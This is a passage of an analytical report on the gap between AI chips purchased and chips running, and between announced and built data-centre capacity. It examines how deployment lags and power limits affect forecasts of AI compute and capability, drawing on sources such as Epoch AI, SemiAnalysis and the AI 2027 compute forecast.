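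Buying early weakens one of Jassy's arguments for why Amazon's spending is safe. He said the company has to commit to buildings two years ahead but to servers only a few months ahead, so it could stop buying servers if demand faded. The earlier Amazon buys them, the less time it has to change its mind. If several cloud companies buy early to keep chips from each other, each may be acting sensibly even though the industry holds more idle chips than it needs to.

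Early purchases also tie up cash, but Amazon's cash flow is a poor guide to how many chips it has in storage. Its free cash flow fell from $18.2 billion in the twelve months to June 2025 to negative $7.6 billion in the twelve months to June 2026. The later period ended before the August deliveries, and Amazon's spending also covered buildings and equipment already in use.

### How far the two cases generalise

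Microsoft and Amazon have acknowledged holding chips they cannot yet run. The gap between purchased and running chips is therefore real at two of the largest buyers, not just a result of the lag Epoch AI assumes. Their statements do not establish the size of the gap across the industry. 龙 extrapolates from Amazon to every company competing for Nvidia's chips and estimates that tens of billions of dollars of hardware is idle.

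That could be right, but the two cases provide little basis for it. Suppose all five hyperscalers each received $3 billion of racks a month before their sites were ready. Together they would have $7.5 billion of racks in storage if the average wait were two weeks, and $90 billion if it were six months. The $3 billion is also a guess for the other four. Google, Meta and Oracle may have more or less trouble than Amazon, and the news is unlikely to cover a company that installs its racks on time.

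A better estimate would need the dates on which the same racks arrived and started work, company by company.

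## Comparing investment announcements with what was built

The racks in Amazon's warehouses are real equipment, but many of the gigawatts that companies announce do not yet have a building, power supply or chip order. It can take years to find out which ones will.

### What an announcement commits a company to

Proposals are the least binding announcements. Rubix Data Centers has proposed a site in Kentucky that could use up to 2 gigawatts, but Data Center Frontier's *The Gigawatt Buildout Faces the Execution Test* points out that nobody has contracted or approved that amount. A letter of intent names a partner but usually lets either side withdraw. An option lets a company take more space or power later without obliging it to. A spending figure is often a maximum, so the company can spend much less without contradicting its announcement.

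Leases, power contracts and chip orders are firmer than investment announcements because breaking them costs money, but each covers only part of what a data centre needs. OpenAI has contracted with Georgia Power for 3.2 gigawatts at a campus in Effingham County, in phases from 2028 to 2032. The contract secures electricity for chips that OpenAI may not have ordered yet.

A site can have two capacity figures even when its contracts are firm. Hut 8, a data-centre developer, calls its Beacon Point campus in Texas a 1-gigawatt site because it has secured 1,000 megawatts from the utility. Its tenant has leased 704 megawatts of IT power, and cooling and other overheads account for the difference.

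Many announcements give a project's final size but a date for only the first phase. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a 1.2-gigawatt project in San Marcos, Texas, whose developer planned to have 50 megawatts running in 2026. Some public estimates included the full 1.2 gigawatts in that year's capacity, 24 times what the developer had planned.

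### One gigawatt, several announcements

A large AI data centre usually involves several companies, and each can announce it as its own. At Abilene, Crusoe develops the buildings, Oracle owns the chips, Nvidia makes them and OpenAI uses them. If all four announced the same gigawatt, adding up their press releases would give four gigawatts instead of one.

Announced spending can also be counted more than once. Suppose that, at Epoch AI's prices for one gigawatt of IT power, the developer announces a $12 billion site, the equipment supplier a $26 billion sale and the cloud company a $38 billion project that includes both. The announcements add up to $76 billion for a $38 billion data centre. If the AI company also announces its future rent, the total rises again, although that rent pays for the same buildings and machines.

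Projects can also change hands. OpenAI and Oracle discussed expanding Abilene from 1.2 to about 2 gigawatts. According to PowerStack, a newsletter from the research firm Sightline Climate, the talks failed over financing and OpenAI's frequently changing forecasts of its needs. Microsoft then took the adjacent 900-megawatt site. Anyone who had counted the expansion in OpenAI's total would now have to move it to Microsoft's.

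Utilities face a similar risk of double counting before construction starts. *Data Centers and Power* (Miller, 2026) reports that several providers may each request power to serve the same prospective customer. The safest way to avoid double counting is to list capacity by building and record each company's role there.

### Stargate from announcement to operation

OpenAI announced Stargate, its data-centre programme with Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, in January 2025. Fortune (2025) described it as a half-trillion-dollar initiative, and its capacity target is 10 gigawatts. Aigazine relayed a Barclays Research estimate that about 7 gigawatts, or $400 billion, was already "locked in", and that the programme would reach the full 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025. The estimate must have referred to agreements, because Stargate had only the first two buildings at Abilene running in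 the United States at the time.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) surveyed the programme's seven US sites in April 2026 and projected that they would exceed 9 gigawatts of total facility power by 2029.

| Site | Planned facility power | Construction began | State in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Spring 2024 | Partly running |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Summer 2025 | Roof going onto the first building |
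| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Summer 2025 | Steel frame and roof on the first building |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Late 2025 | Foundations |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Late 2025 | Foundations |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Early 2026 | Foundations |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Late 2025 | Some cleared land |

Epoch AI's survey originally listed 0.6 gigawatts as operating at Abilene. Six days later, after Oracle made a statement about the site, Epoch AI reduced the figure to 0.3 gigawatts, about 3% of the planned total.

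By November 2026 the share was about 12%. Epoch AI now counts all eight buildings at Abilene as running, with 824 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.15 gigawatts for the whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.4. The share is 9% if we count only the six buildings that Oracle has confirmed handing over.

Progress at the other sites has been mixed. In Shackelford County, the supplier of on-site power had a permit for 709 megawatts of gas engines, less than half of what the campus needs. Thomas (2026) reported in Cleanview's newsletter that the supplier received a new permit for 2,582 megawatts on 19 November. The timing may matter, because the state's governor-elect has said she would pause new data-centre permits but has no power to stop projects that already have them.

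The New Mexico site, almost a quarter of the programme, depends on a gas pipeline that nobody has started to build. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. By then New Mexico's land office had refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and federal regulators had opened a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who work for SemiAnalysis, therefore expect no power there before 2029. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated in September, still projects 5.1 million H100 equivalents at the site in the last quarter of 2028. If the pipeline is the bottleneck, the buildings could be finished well before there is power to run any chips.

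The projected computing power is less certain than the projected megawatts. Milam County and Abilene have the same planned facility power, but Epoch AI expects 2.5 million H100e at Milam and 1.0 million at Abilene because it assumes later sites will get more efficient chips. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* listed no IT power as online at Milam.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its capacity expectations for 2027, after candidates who favour restrictions on data centres won in the US elections.

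### What $500 billion would buy

At $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, $500 billion would pay for about 13 gigawatts. At the equivalent $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, it would pay for nearly 17. Stargate's target is only 10 gigawatts, so either each gigawatt costs more than Epoch AI assumes or the $500 billion covers more than construction.

On-site power plants could explain much of the difference. According to Cleanview, Crusoe's chief executive said its data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including gas plants but not chips, compared with the usual $9 to $11 billion for a building. If the $19.2 billion is per gigawatt of IT power, adding Epoch AI's $26 billion for servers and networking gives about $45 billion per gigawatt, or $450 billion for 10 gigawatts. But not every Stargate site will have its own gas plant. Future chips may also cost more per megawatt than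 the single price Epoch AI uses, and the budget may include financing, running costs or replacement hardware.

The mismatch is wider for the seven surveyed sites, which would cost about $280 billion at $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, little more than half of the announced sum. Epoch AI's cost estimates for individual sites, including $31.2 billion for Abilene and $32.5 billion for Milam, cannot resolve the mismatch because Epoch AI calculated them from a price of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The $500 billion is best treated as a budget of unknown scope, so converting it into chips would give a number with little meaning.

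### How many proposed projects get built

Stargate has unusually rich backers, so it may not be typical. Uptime Institute has followed 250 data-centre projects worldwide, each of more than 100 megawatts and proposed between 2021 and 2024. By January 2026, 12% had early phases running and 37% were in development with nothing running yet. Another 48% were uncertain, delayed or stalled, and developers had cancelled 3%. Uptime Institute concludes that the last two groups, 51% of the total, will not go ahead or will shrink.

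That conclusion is a forecast, since few of these projects have been abandoned and some of the delayed ones may recover. Uptime Institute also expects that companies will eventually use only 25% of the power proposed since 2021. It reasons that half of the projects will go ahead and that half of those will reach their planned power. But this gives 25% only if the projects that go ahead but fall short use no power. If they reached half of their planned power on average, and were similar in size to the others, the result would be about 38%. Proposals from 2021 to 2025 total 306 gigawatts, so the difference is nearly 40 gigawatts.

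Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) found that historically about 72% of US data centres due to open within the next four quarters did so on schedule. The bank expects this to fall to about 60% for capacity due in the next year and 50% for capacity due in the next two years. Its success rate is higher than Uptime Institute's partly because a project due within a year has usually cleared its early obstacles.

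A common reason to doubt announced projects is that their developers lack experience. Miller reports that Aurora Energy Research was tracking 277 gigawatts of planned capacity in May 2026. Companies that had never operated a data centre accounted for 145 gigawatts, or 52%. Another 51 gigawatts came from firms whose plans were 10 to 500 times the size of what they already ran. The remaining 81 gigawatts came from operators whose plans were more in proportion to their existing capacity.

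BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different sample. Of the 100 largest US projects, 52 belong to companies that have never built a data centre, and those projects account for 87 gigawatts. BloombergNEF says this inexperience may not lead to cancellations but does increase the risk of problems during construction.

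Inexperienced developers can build quickly. Cleanview notes that Crusoe had never built a large data centre before Abilene, yet it finished the first two buildings in record time before falling behind on the next two. DataOne, a developer with no US track record, promised 100 megawatts in New Jersey by the end of 2025. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that only about 25 megawatts were running in mid-December and that the first 50-megawatt building took 10 to 11 months instead of the planned four. They still call that very fast by industry standards, but anyone relying on the announced figure would have overstated the site's capacity at the end of 2025 by a factor of about four.

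### The claim that half of 2026's data centres were in trouble

In spring 2026 several news outlets reported that half of the US data centres due that year faced delay or cancellation. The figures came from Sightline Climate, which had published its *Data Center Outlook* in February. A notice on Utility Dive (2026) describes the sample as 777 data centres larger than 50 megawatts, all announced since 2024 and totalling 190 gigawatts. About 140 of these projects, totalling at least 16 gigawatts, were due in 2026. Only about 5 gigawatts of that capacity were under construction, and 11 gigawatts had not progressed beyond the announcement.

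Sightline forecast that 30 to 50% of the 2026 capacity would be late. It had counted only nine cancellations, according to Latitude Media (2026), and 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 had been late. Knuhtsen and colleagues trace the harsher version to a Bloomberg article of 1 April, which used Sightline's figures of 12 gigawatts due and 5 under construction in the United States. Other outlets turned this into headlines about cancelled data centres.

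Sightline's forecast is hard to reconcile with its count of capacity under construction. If 50 to 70% of the 16 gigawatts opened on time, 8 to 11 gigawatts would open, at least 3 more than were under construction in February. Sightline says projects normally take 12 to 18 months to build, so those not started by February were very unlikely to finish in 2026. Either the forecast was too optimistic or the count missed some construction.

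Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline's count was far too low. By their estimate, the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction, not counting what other developers were building for them. They say Sightline's sample leans towards large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be delayed.

Figures for 2025 support this objection. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), which draws on Sightline, puts the capacity that came online that year at nearly 6 gigawatts. Goldman Sachs counts 8.5 gigawatts in the United States alone. Editorji's *AI-driven data centre demand far outstrips supply despite record hyperscaler spending* cites a figure of 8.9 gigawatts from the investment bank Jefferies. Sightline's sample therefore seems to leave out much of what gets built.

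SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, so it has a commercial interest in making this criticism. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that, over six months, their forecasts for the end of 2026 moved by only about 1% for buildings that the large cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for rented space. This shows that the forecasts are stable, but not that they are accurate. They also highlight their prediction that CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts of active power by the end of 2026. CoreWeave reached that level in September, so the prediction was, if anything, slightly low.

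SemiAnalysis tells real projects from speculative ones by checking for control of the land, a definite source of power and approved permits. It considers a project past the riskiest stage when the project has at least two of these, and preferably all three. Orders for equipment with long delivery times are another good sign, since suppliers want deposits.

### Forecasts that rise with the announcements

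Despite these delays, forecasts of total capacity have risen. In July 2026 BloombergNEF predicted that the United States would have 118 gigawatts of installed data-centre capacity in 2030, 52% more than it had predicted in December 2025. The earlier forecast was therefore about 78 gigawatts. "Installed" here refers to the power capacity of all data centres, not to chips in racks, with AI making up more than half.

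BloombergNEF attributes the increase mainly to another 101 gigawatts of projects that developers had announced since December. The forecast is therefore partly a discounted total of announcements, and is not independent evidence that developers will build what they announced. If many of the new projects are speculative, some of the increase may be too.

Goldman Sachs's figures imply that the US had about 45 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Reaching 118 by the end of 2030 would take about 15 gigawatts a year, compared with the 8.5 added in 2025, which is a high but not absurd pace. Goldman Sachs expects faster growth, to about 95 gigawatts by the end of 2027. BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 gigawatts of new data-centre demand in a year, so much of the extra power would have to come from on-site gas.

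BloombergNEF also tested what would happen if data centres grew as fast as projected chip sales. The United States would then need 63 gigawatts more by 2033 than BloombergNEF expects companies to build. It suggests companies could close this gap by buying fewer chips, replacing them sooner, sending more abroad or building faster. If none of this happens, more chips will spend time in storage.

### Ed Zitron's case that little is being built

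Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, is much more sceptical than the forecasters. In May 2026, Zitron argued in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At that nobody had built a 1-gigawatt data centre and that probably no more than 3 gigawatts of capacity had come online in two years. Zitron believed that at most a million of the 3 million Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped by October 2025 were running and that the rest were in warehouses.

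Some of the criticism is correct. Amazon called its New Carlisle campus in Indiana "fully operational" when seven of the 30 planned buildings were running. Microsoft said it had added about a gigawatt in each of two consecutive quarters, and did not answer when Zitron asked whether that capacity was active. Zitron's sources were also right that only two buildings at Abilene were running.

The conclusion about the whole industry is much weaker, because Zitron mostly searched for announced projects that had since opened. This method misses leased space, extensions to older campuses and unpublicised sites. Goldman Sachs counts 14.9 gigawatts of new US capacity in 2024 and 2025, five times Zitron's figure, though its count includes data centres without AI chips.

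Zitron's conversion from power to chips also contains a large error. The newsletter equates 2.96 gigawatts of IT power with about 284,600 H100s, or more than 10 kilowatts each. An H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts with its share of other equipment, so the same power would run about 2 million of them. Zitron may have used the power of an eight-GPU server as the figure for a single GPU.

Three sites could account for half of Zitron's million Blackwells. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had power for about 230,000 in April 2026, that the two buildings at Abilene held 100,000, and that the first Fairwater building in Wisconsin had room for about 176,000. Zitron disputes the Fairwater estimate and puts the building at 117 megawatts, based on a 2023 permit application. The other two sites would still account for about a third of a million.

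Construction at the largest sites has also been fast. Cleanview reports that Amazon finished the first 500 megawatts at New Carlisle in June 2025 and passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026, two months before Zitron wrote that no such data centre existed. By November, Epoch AI estimated the site's IT power alone at 1,037 megawatts. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis from 2026, finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has been doubling every seven months. Zitron could still object that New Carlisle is unfinished, since its planned size is 2.2 gigawatts.

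### Questions to ask of an announcement

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a lease on a campus in Ohio, separate from the Stargate site at Lordstown. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives enough detail to work out how far along the project is.

| Question | Answer for the Ohio campus |
|---|---|
| What has each company committed to? | OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and run the site. Nvidia guarantees the first 4.25 GW. |
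| What do the gigawatts measure? | New energy infrastructure of "at least" 10 GW |
| How much is due, and when? | 800 MW of computing capacity in 2028, with construction continuing until 2032 |
| Are land, power and permits in place? | The land is a former uranium plant. SB Energy plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. |
| Has anyone bought the chips? | The site should eventually hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, but Deutscher mentions no order. |
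| What is running? | Nothing |

The 10 gigawatts are therefore the announced capacity of the power supply. If all of it served the campus at a peak PUE of 1.4, the computing equipment could draw about 7 gigawatts, or less if some of the generators were spares. OpenAI's lease, SB Energy's construction and Nvidia's guarantee all concern the same site, so a national total should count it only once.

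The lease is stronger evidence than a proposal, but the companies have also planned for the possibility that OpenAI will leave. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI drops the lease and nobody replaces it, and to pay up to $105 billion if SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss. This guarantee makes it more likely that somebody will finish the buildings, but it is weaker evidence of demand for chips because Nvidia hopes to sell them.

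The 800 megawatts due in 2028 are the most useful figure for a forecast. Goldman Sachs's rate of about 50% for capacity due within two years is a reasonable first guess at their chance of arriving on time. The remaining capacity, due as late as 2032, should have a lower chance because on-time rates fall the further ahead a project is scheduled.

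## How the gaps change forecasts of AI capability

Developers with more computing power can train larger models and run more experiments, so many forecasts of AI's future abilities start with a forecast of computing power. Forecasts that count chips companies have bought or announced can predict these abilities too early, because late buildings and missing power can delay the chips' use. The size of the error depends mainly on whether the wait between purchase and use stays the same or keeps growing.

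### How the deployment lag affects growth

If chips start running L years after purchase and purchases grow by a factor of g each year, the share of purchased compute that is running is g⁻ᴸ. With g = 3.3, Epoch AI's estimate of growth since 2022, that share is about 74% for a three-month lag and 55% for a six-month lag. Epoch AI has since reported that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. With g = 2.5, the shares are 80% and 63%. The gap therefore narrows when sales growth slows, even if the lag stays the same.

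Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not yet contributed to revenue in the quarter that ended in July.

A constant lag between buying chips and running them delays growth in running compute without slowing it. If purchases grow 3.3-fold a year, so does running compute, three or six months later. A forecaster who overlooks a constant six-month lag will predict every milestone six months too early, however distant it is.

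A changing lag affects the growth rate itself. If the lag lengthens by d years in the course of a year, running compute grows by a factor of g^(1 − d) that year:

| Change in the lag during the year | Growth in running compute if purchases grow 3.3-fold | Growth if purchases grow 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Three months shorter | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| No change | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Three months longer | 2.4 | 2.0 |
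| Six months longer | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Twelve months longer | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the last row, no new chips start running. Once the lag stops lengthening, running compute returns to its full growth rate, but it stays behind by the time already lost unless operators shorten the lag again. Some have done so, including CoreWeave, whose lag as assumed by Epoch AI fell by almost two months during 2025. A drop of that size would raise a year's growth from 3.3-fold to about 3.9-fold.

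### When power sets the limit

The lag formula assumes that each chip gets its power after a wait. If an operator cannot get enough power for the chips it already has, another relation applies:

growth in running compute = growth in power × growth in operations per watt

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that record power at a single site has doubled every ten months and record computing capacity every seven months. Those rates equal 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth a year, so operations per watt at the record sites have grown about 1.4-fold a year.

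OpenAI's growth gives similar numbers. Epoch AI estimates that the company's capacity rose from 103,000 to 386,000 H100e during 2024, while its power tripled. That implies that operations per watt rose by a factor of about 1.25, though this is uncertain because OpenAI rounded its power figures. The factor for 2025 was about 1.4. Dean (2025) assumed 1.26 in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*.

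If compute per watt grows 1.4-fold a year, a company whose power supply grows 1.5-fold a year can increase its compute 2.1-fold a year. Even with no new power, it can increase its compute by replacing old chips. A megawatt that runs 688 H100s could instead run GB200s with as much compute as about 1,210 H100s, an increase of 76%.

If purchased compute grew 2.5-fold a year while power limited running compute to 2.1-fold growth, the share of purchased compute that is running would fall from 80% to 67% after one year and 56% after two. Buyers would probably cut their orders before the gap became much wider, so the power limit would then slow purchases too.

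Slower growth in power also need not mean an equal slowdown in compute. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its power would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from about threefold. With the same 1.4-fold annual gain in compute per watt, its compute would still grow 3.5-fold a year.

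### Whether power will limit AI before 2030

Several organisations expect power to be the main constraint. The research firm Gartner suggests that by 2030 access to power may limit AI more than the supply of chips (reported in Amir, 2026, *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon*). The International Energy Agency found that electricity production and distribution were barely keeping up with AI data centres (reported in Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*).

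*The AI Power Surge*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares financing, chip supply and electricity as possible constraints on AI growth. In its fastest scenario, cumulative spending reaches $2.35 trillion by 2030 and AI adds 83.7 gigawatts of demand to the US grid. CSIS considers the financing manageable and the chip shortage surmountable, but thinks supplying the power would pose significant problems.

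By contrast, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that energy will probably not stop training runs from growing before the end of the decade. It estimates that the largest runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts and that US construction can probably support runs of around 10 gigawatts, so the upper part of the range exceeds the expected supply. BloombergNEF's forecast implies that all US data centres together will add about 16 gigawatts in a year, as much as a single run at the top of that range would use.

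These views conflict less than they seem to because Gartner, the IEA and CSIS consider the industry's total demand, while Bengio and colleagues ask whether one developer could power one very large run. A rich developer might still get its 10 gigawatts in a country short of power, leaving less for other users.

The outlook for total compute is harder to reconcile with recent growth. If AI data centres' power demand doubles in four or five years, it grows by 15 to 19% a year. With operations per watt rising 1.4-fold a year, compute would grow only 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year, well below the recent 2.5-fold growth in sales. Either AI data centres will use more power than the IEA expects, or chip efficiency will improve faster, or sales growth will slow sharply.

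Power shortages have not yet visibly slowed growth at the largest sites. The record site size was still doubling every ten months in September 2026, and on-site gas plants let some developers avoid waiting for a grid connection. Power shortages therefore seem more likely to slow the industry's total growth before 2030 than to stop the largest training runs.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

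Dean's forecast is nominal because it starts with chip production and doesn't allow for any delay between making a chip and using it. It projects that the world's AI computing capacity will grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.35 a year and higher production a factor of 1.65. The limits on production are advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the supply of fast memory.

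The early part of the forecast has held up well. Dean expected 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of about 20 million sold.

Dean then works out how much compute goes into each training run:

training compute = world stock × company's share × share used for training × useful output per chip × time

The stock is 38 million H100e for Agent-2, a fictional model that trains from April 2026 to March 2027. The leading company uses 14% of the stock and devotes 36% of that share to training, which leaves about 1.9 million H100e. These perform roughly 2 × 10²⁸ operations in a year at about a third of their peak 16-bit speed.

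Dean's estimate of OpenAI's share of the world stock at the end of 2024 already allows for a normal lag. It divides the H100s that OpenAI was renting, about 460,000 and close to energised compute, by a nominal world stock of 8.5 million. Replacing the 38 million with the number of chips running would therefore count the same delay twice, and with a lag of three months it would reduce the result by 18%. Only a longer lag would require a correction. If the lag grew by six months, the training compute would fall by a third, to about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations.

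Energised figures would matter more for how the forecast treats power. Dean calculates power demand from the number of chips and does not let power supply limit that number. The result is about 60 gigawatts for AI worldwide at the end of 2027, including 50 in the United States. If the US had the same share of Dean's 15 gigawatts for 2025, it would need to add nearly 19 gigawatts a year for AI alone. Goldman Sachs counted only 8.5 gigawatts of new US data-centre capacity of all kinds in 2025. Dean argues that 50 gigawatts would be only about 3.5% of US generating capacity, but that comparison leaves out the wait for grid connections. Unless construction speeds up greatly, some of the 100 million H100e would have to wait for power or go abroad.

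Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's forecast of the same name and adds announced data-centre projects, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either is right.

### Epoch AI's projections

Epoch AI's record for the largest data centre is close to energised compute, because Epoch AI counts a building only once it appears to be operating. It fitted the 3.3-fold growth rate to ten record-setting observations since August 2024. When it varied the estimates at random to reflect their uncertainty, the rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold.

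The projection for future sites depends on construction schedules, and Epoch AI says delays are more likely than early completion. In June 2026, it expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July and no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. It expected Google's Goodnight site to reach 2.0 million in October 2027 and a site developed by QTS in Cedar Rapids to reach 3.5 million in mid-November.

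Such delays could affect Epoch AI's forecast of training runs. In November 2025, Epoch AI extrapolated the growth of past runs and found that the largest run in two years' time could use about 2.5 million H100e. By its later schedule, no single site would have that many before mid-November 2027. Because a large run takes months, a developer would have to combine several sites to keep to the trend, or start the run later.

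Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts its forecast from investment. It projects that ten notable models will have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training by 2026, and over 200 by 2030. Companies spend money before their chips run, so if that delay grew, the number of models would reach these totals later.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues base their projection on the computing power used in past training runs, which grew about fivefold a year. Only energised chips could have supplied that power. Epoch AI gives the same growth rate for language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, and estimates that the largest run it had on record, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

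The report's summary says that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030, but its main text says that the trend would give about 3,000-fold growth. Fivefold annual growth would produce the first figure in three years and the second in five. A technical supplement forecasts runs with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, as Dean assumes, such a run would use 400 times the compute of the Grok 4 run. Choosing between 125-fold and 3,000-fold changes the forecast far more than any plausible correction for chips in storage.

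Bengio and colleagues also find that chip production could support training runs with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute, ten times what the trend needs. If only 55 to 80% of the chips were running, there would still be more than enough. Investment is weaker support for their projection, because they cite OpenAI's $500 billion plan, which is only announced capacity.

### From slower compute to later capabilities

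Unlike these forecasts, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much later AI abilities on software tasks would arrive if compute grew more slowly. It uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long a human professional would need. For a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

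Their model treats the time horizon, Y, as a function of training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. The model makes progress in algorithms depend on experimental compute, E, and lets new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. After a while, this leads to:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

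Here λ measures how much progress responds to experimental compute, and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research compute, the two relations combine into:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of research compute

The symbol γ stands for the percentage increase in the time horizon when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates. With their values of about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ ÷ β, the logarithmic growth rate of the time horizon is about 0.9 times that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon, so each would take twice as long to double.

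The test used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use almost the same algorithms. A single value of γ explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. The time horizons levelled off slightly for the largest models, which suggests that returns may diminish.

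For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which imply that growth slows from about 2028. They compared the results with a continuation of the 2018–2025 trend:

| Task length and success rate | Delay from slower compute growth |
|---|---|
| One week, 50% | 2 years |
| One month, 50% | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One month, 80% | 7 years |
| One week, 50%, with diminishing returns | 7 years |

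Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. The same model can be applied to the gap between purchased and running chips. If the deployment lag lengthens once by six months, every later milestone moves back by about six months. A permanent fall in compute growth from g to h does more damage to a milestone that was T years away:

delay = T × (log g ÷ log h − 1)

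If a power limit reduced growth in computing capacity from 3.3-fold to 2.1-fold a year, a milestone expected in one year would arrive about seven months late, and a milestone expected in four years would arrive about two and a half years late. Whether the lag is still growing therefore matters more to a forecaster than how many chips are in warehouses today.

The study's historical part needs little correction for idle chips, because OpenAI rents almost all its computing capacity and its spending is therefore closer to energised compute than to purchases. The projections are less certain, since they describe what OpenAI planned to spend in 2025. Late data centres could bring the slowdown forward, while new contracts could postpone it.

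The most debatable assumption is that compute, rather than researchers' work, limits progress in algorithms. If human researchers are added to the model, halving compute growth still slows growth in the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. But Whitfill and colleagues exclude a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. In Dean's scenario, AI multiplies the pace of research fourfold in early 2027 and far more by the end of the year. If that happened, missing chips would delay AI much less. Yet Dean also expects experiments to become a bottleneck, with their share of the leading company's compute rising from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. Both forecasts assume that compute for experiments matters, but they differ on how much AI researchers could achieve with a limited amount.

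### Total compute and a single training run

A country or company may have plenty of running chips and still be unable to train a very large model. The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so they need fast connections as well as power. If the lag was one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025, but the largest site had only about 470,000, or 3%. Nobody could have combined all 16 million in one training run. At roughly 20% of peak 8-bit speed, which Meta achieved, their total computation would have matched that of the Grok 4 run in about a day.

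Total compute can also grow while the largest site does not. If Epoch AI's schedule is right, the largest site's capacity will stay near 1.1 million H100e from July 2026 until October 2027. With 2.5-fold annual growth, the world's total would roughly triple over the same 15 months. At Meta's rate, Colossus 2 could repeat the Grok 4 run in about two weeks, but it would need almost a year and a half for Dean's Agent-2 run.

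Developers limited by the size of a single site can train for longer on fewer chips or link several sites. IFP, an American think tank, expects them to reach the limits of longer training soon. It expects the largest clusters of 2030 to have about a million chips, use about five gigawatts and probably span several data centres. Dean likewise expects the largest runs to use perhaps two or three data centres. Epoch AI notes that linking campuses is still uncommon, though developers have demonstrated it on a smaller scale. A company may also divide its largest site among several jobs, so even that site's chip count may overstate the number available to one model.

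A compute shortage does not have to affect a company's largest training run. Suppose a developer planned to use 40% of its compute for training, as Dean assumes for 2026, but a quarter of its chips are late. It could keep training at the planned level by cutting everything else by about 42%. This would leave fewer chips for customers and experiments, and in Whitfill and colleagues' model, fewer experiments slow later progress in algorithms.

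Better algorithms can make up for missing hardware because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls about threefold a year, with a range of two- to sixfold. Whitfill and colleagues find a 3.5-fold annual reduction, but their 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37. If a six-month lag leaves a developer with 55% of the compute it has bought, threefold annual progress would make up the difference in six and a half months. It would take ten months at twofold progress and four months at sixfold. A forecast that already includes this progress cannot count it again as compensation for late chips, so the developer would still reach the expected level later than if the chips had arrived on time.

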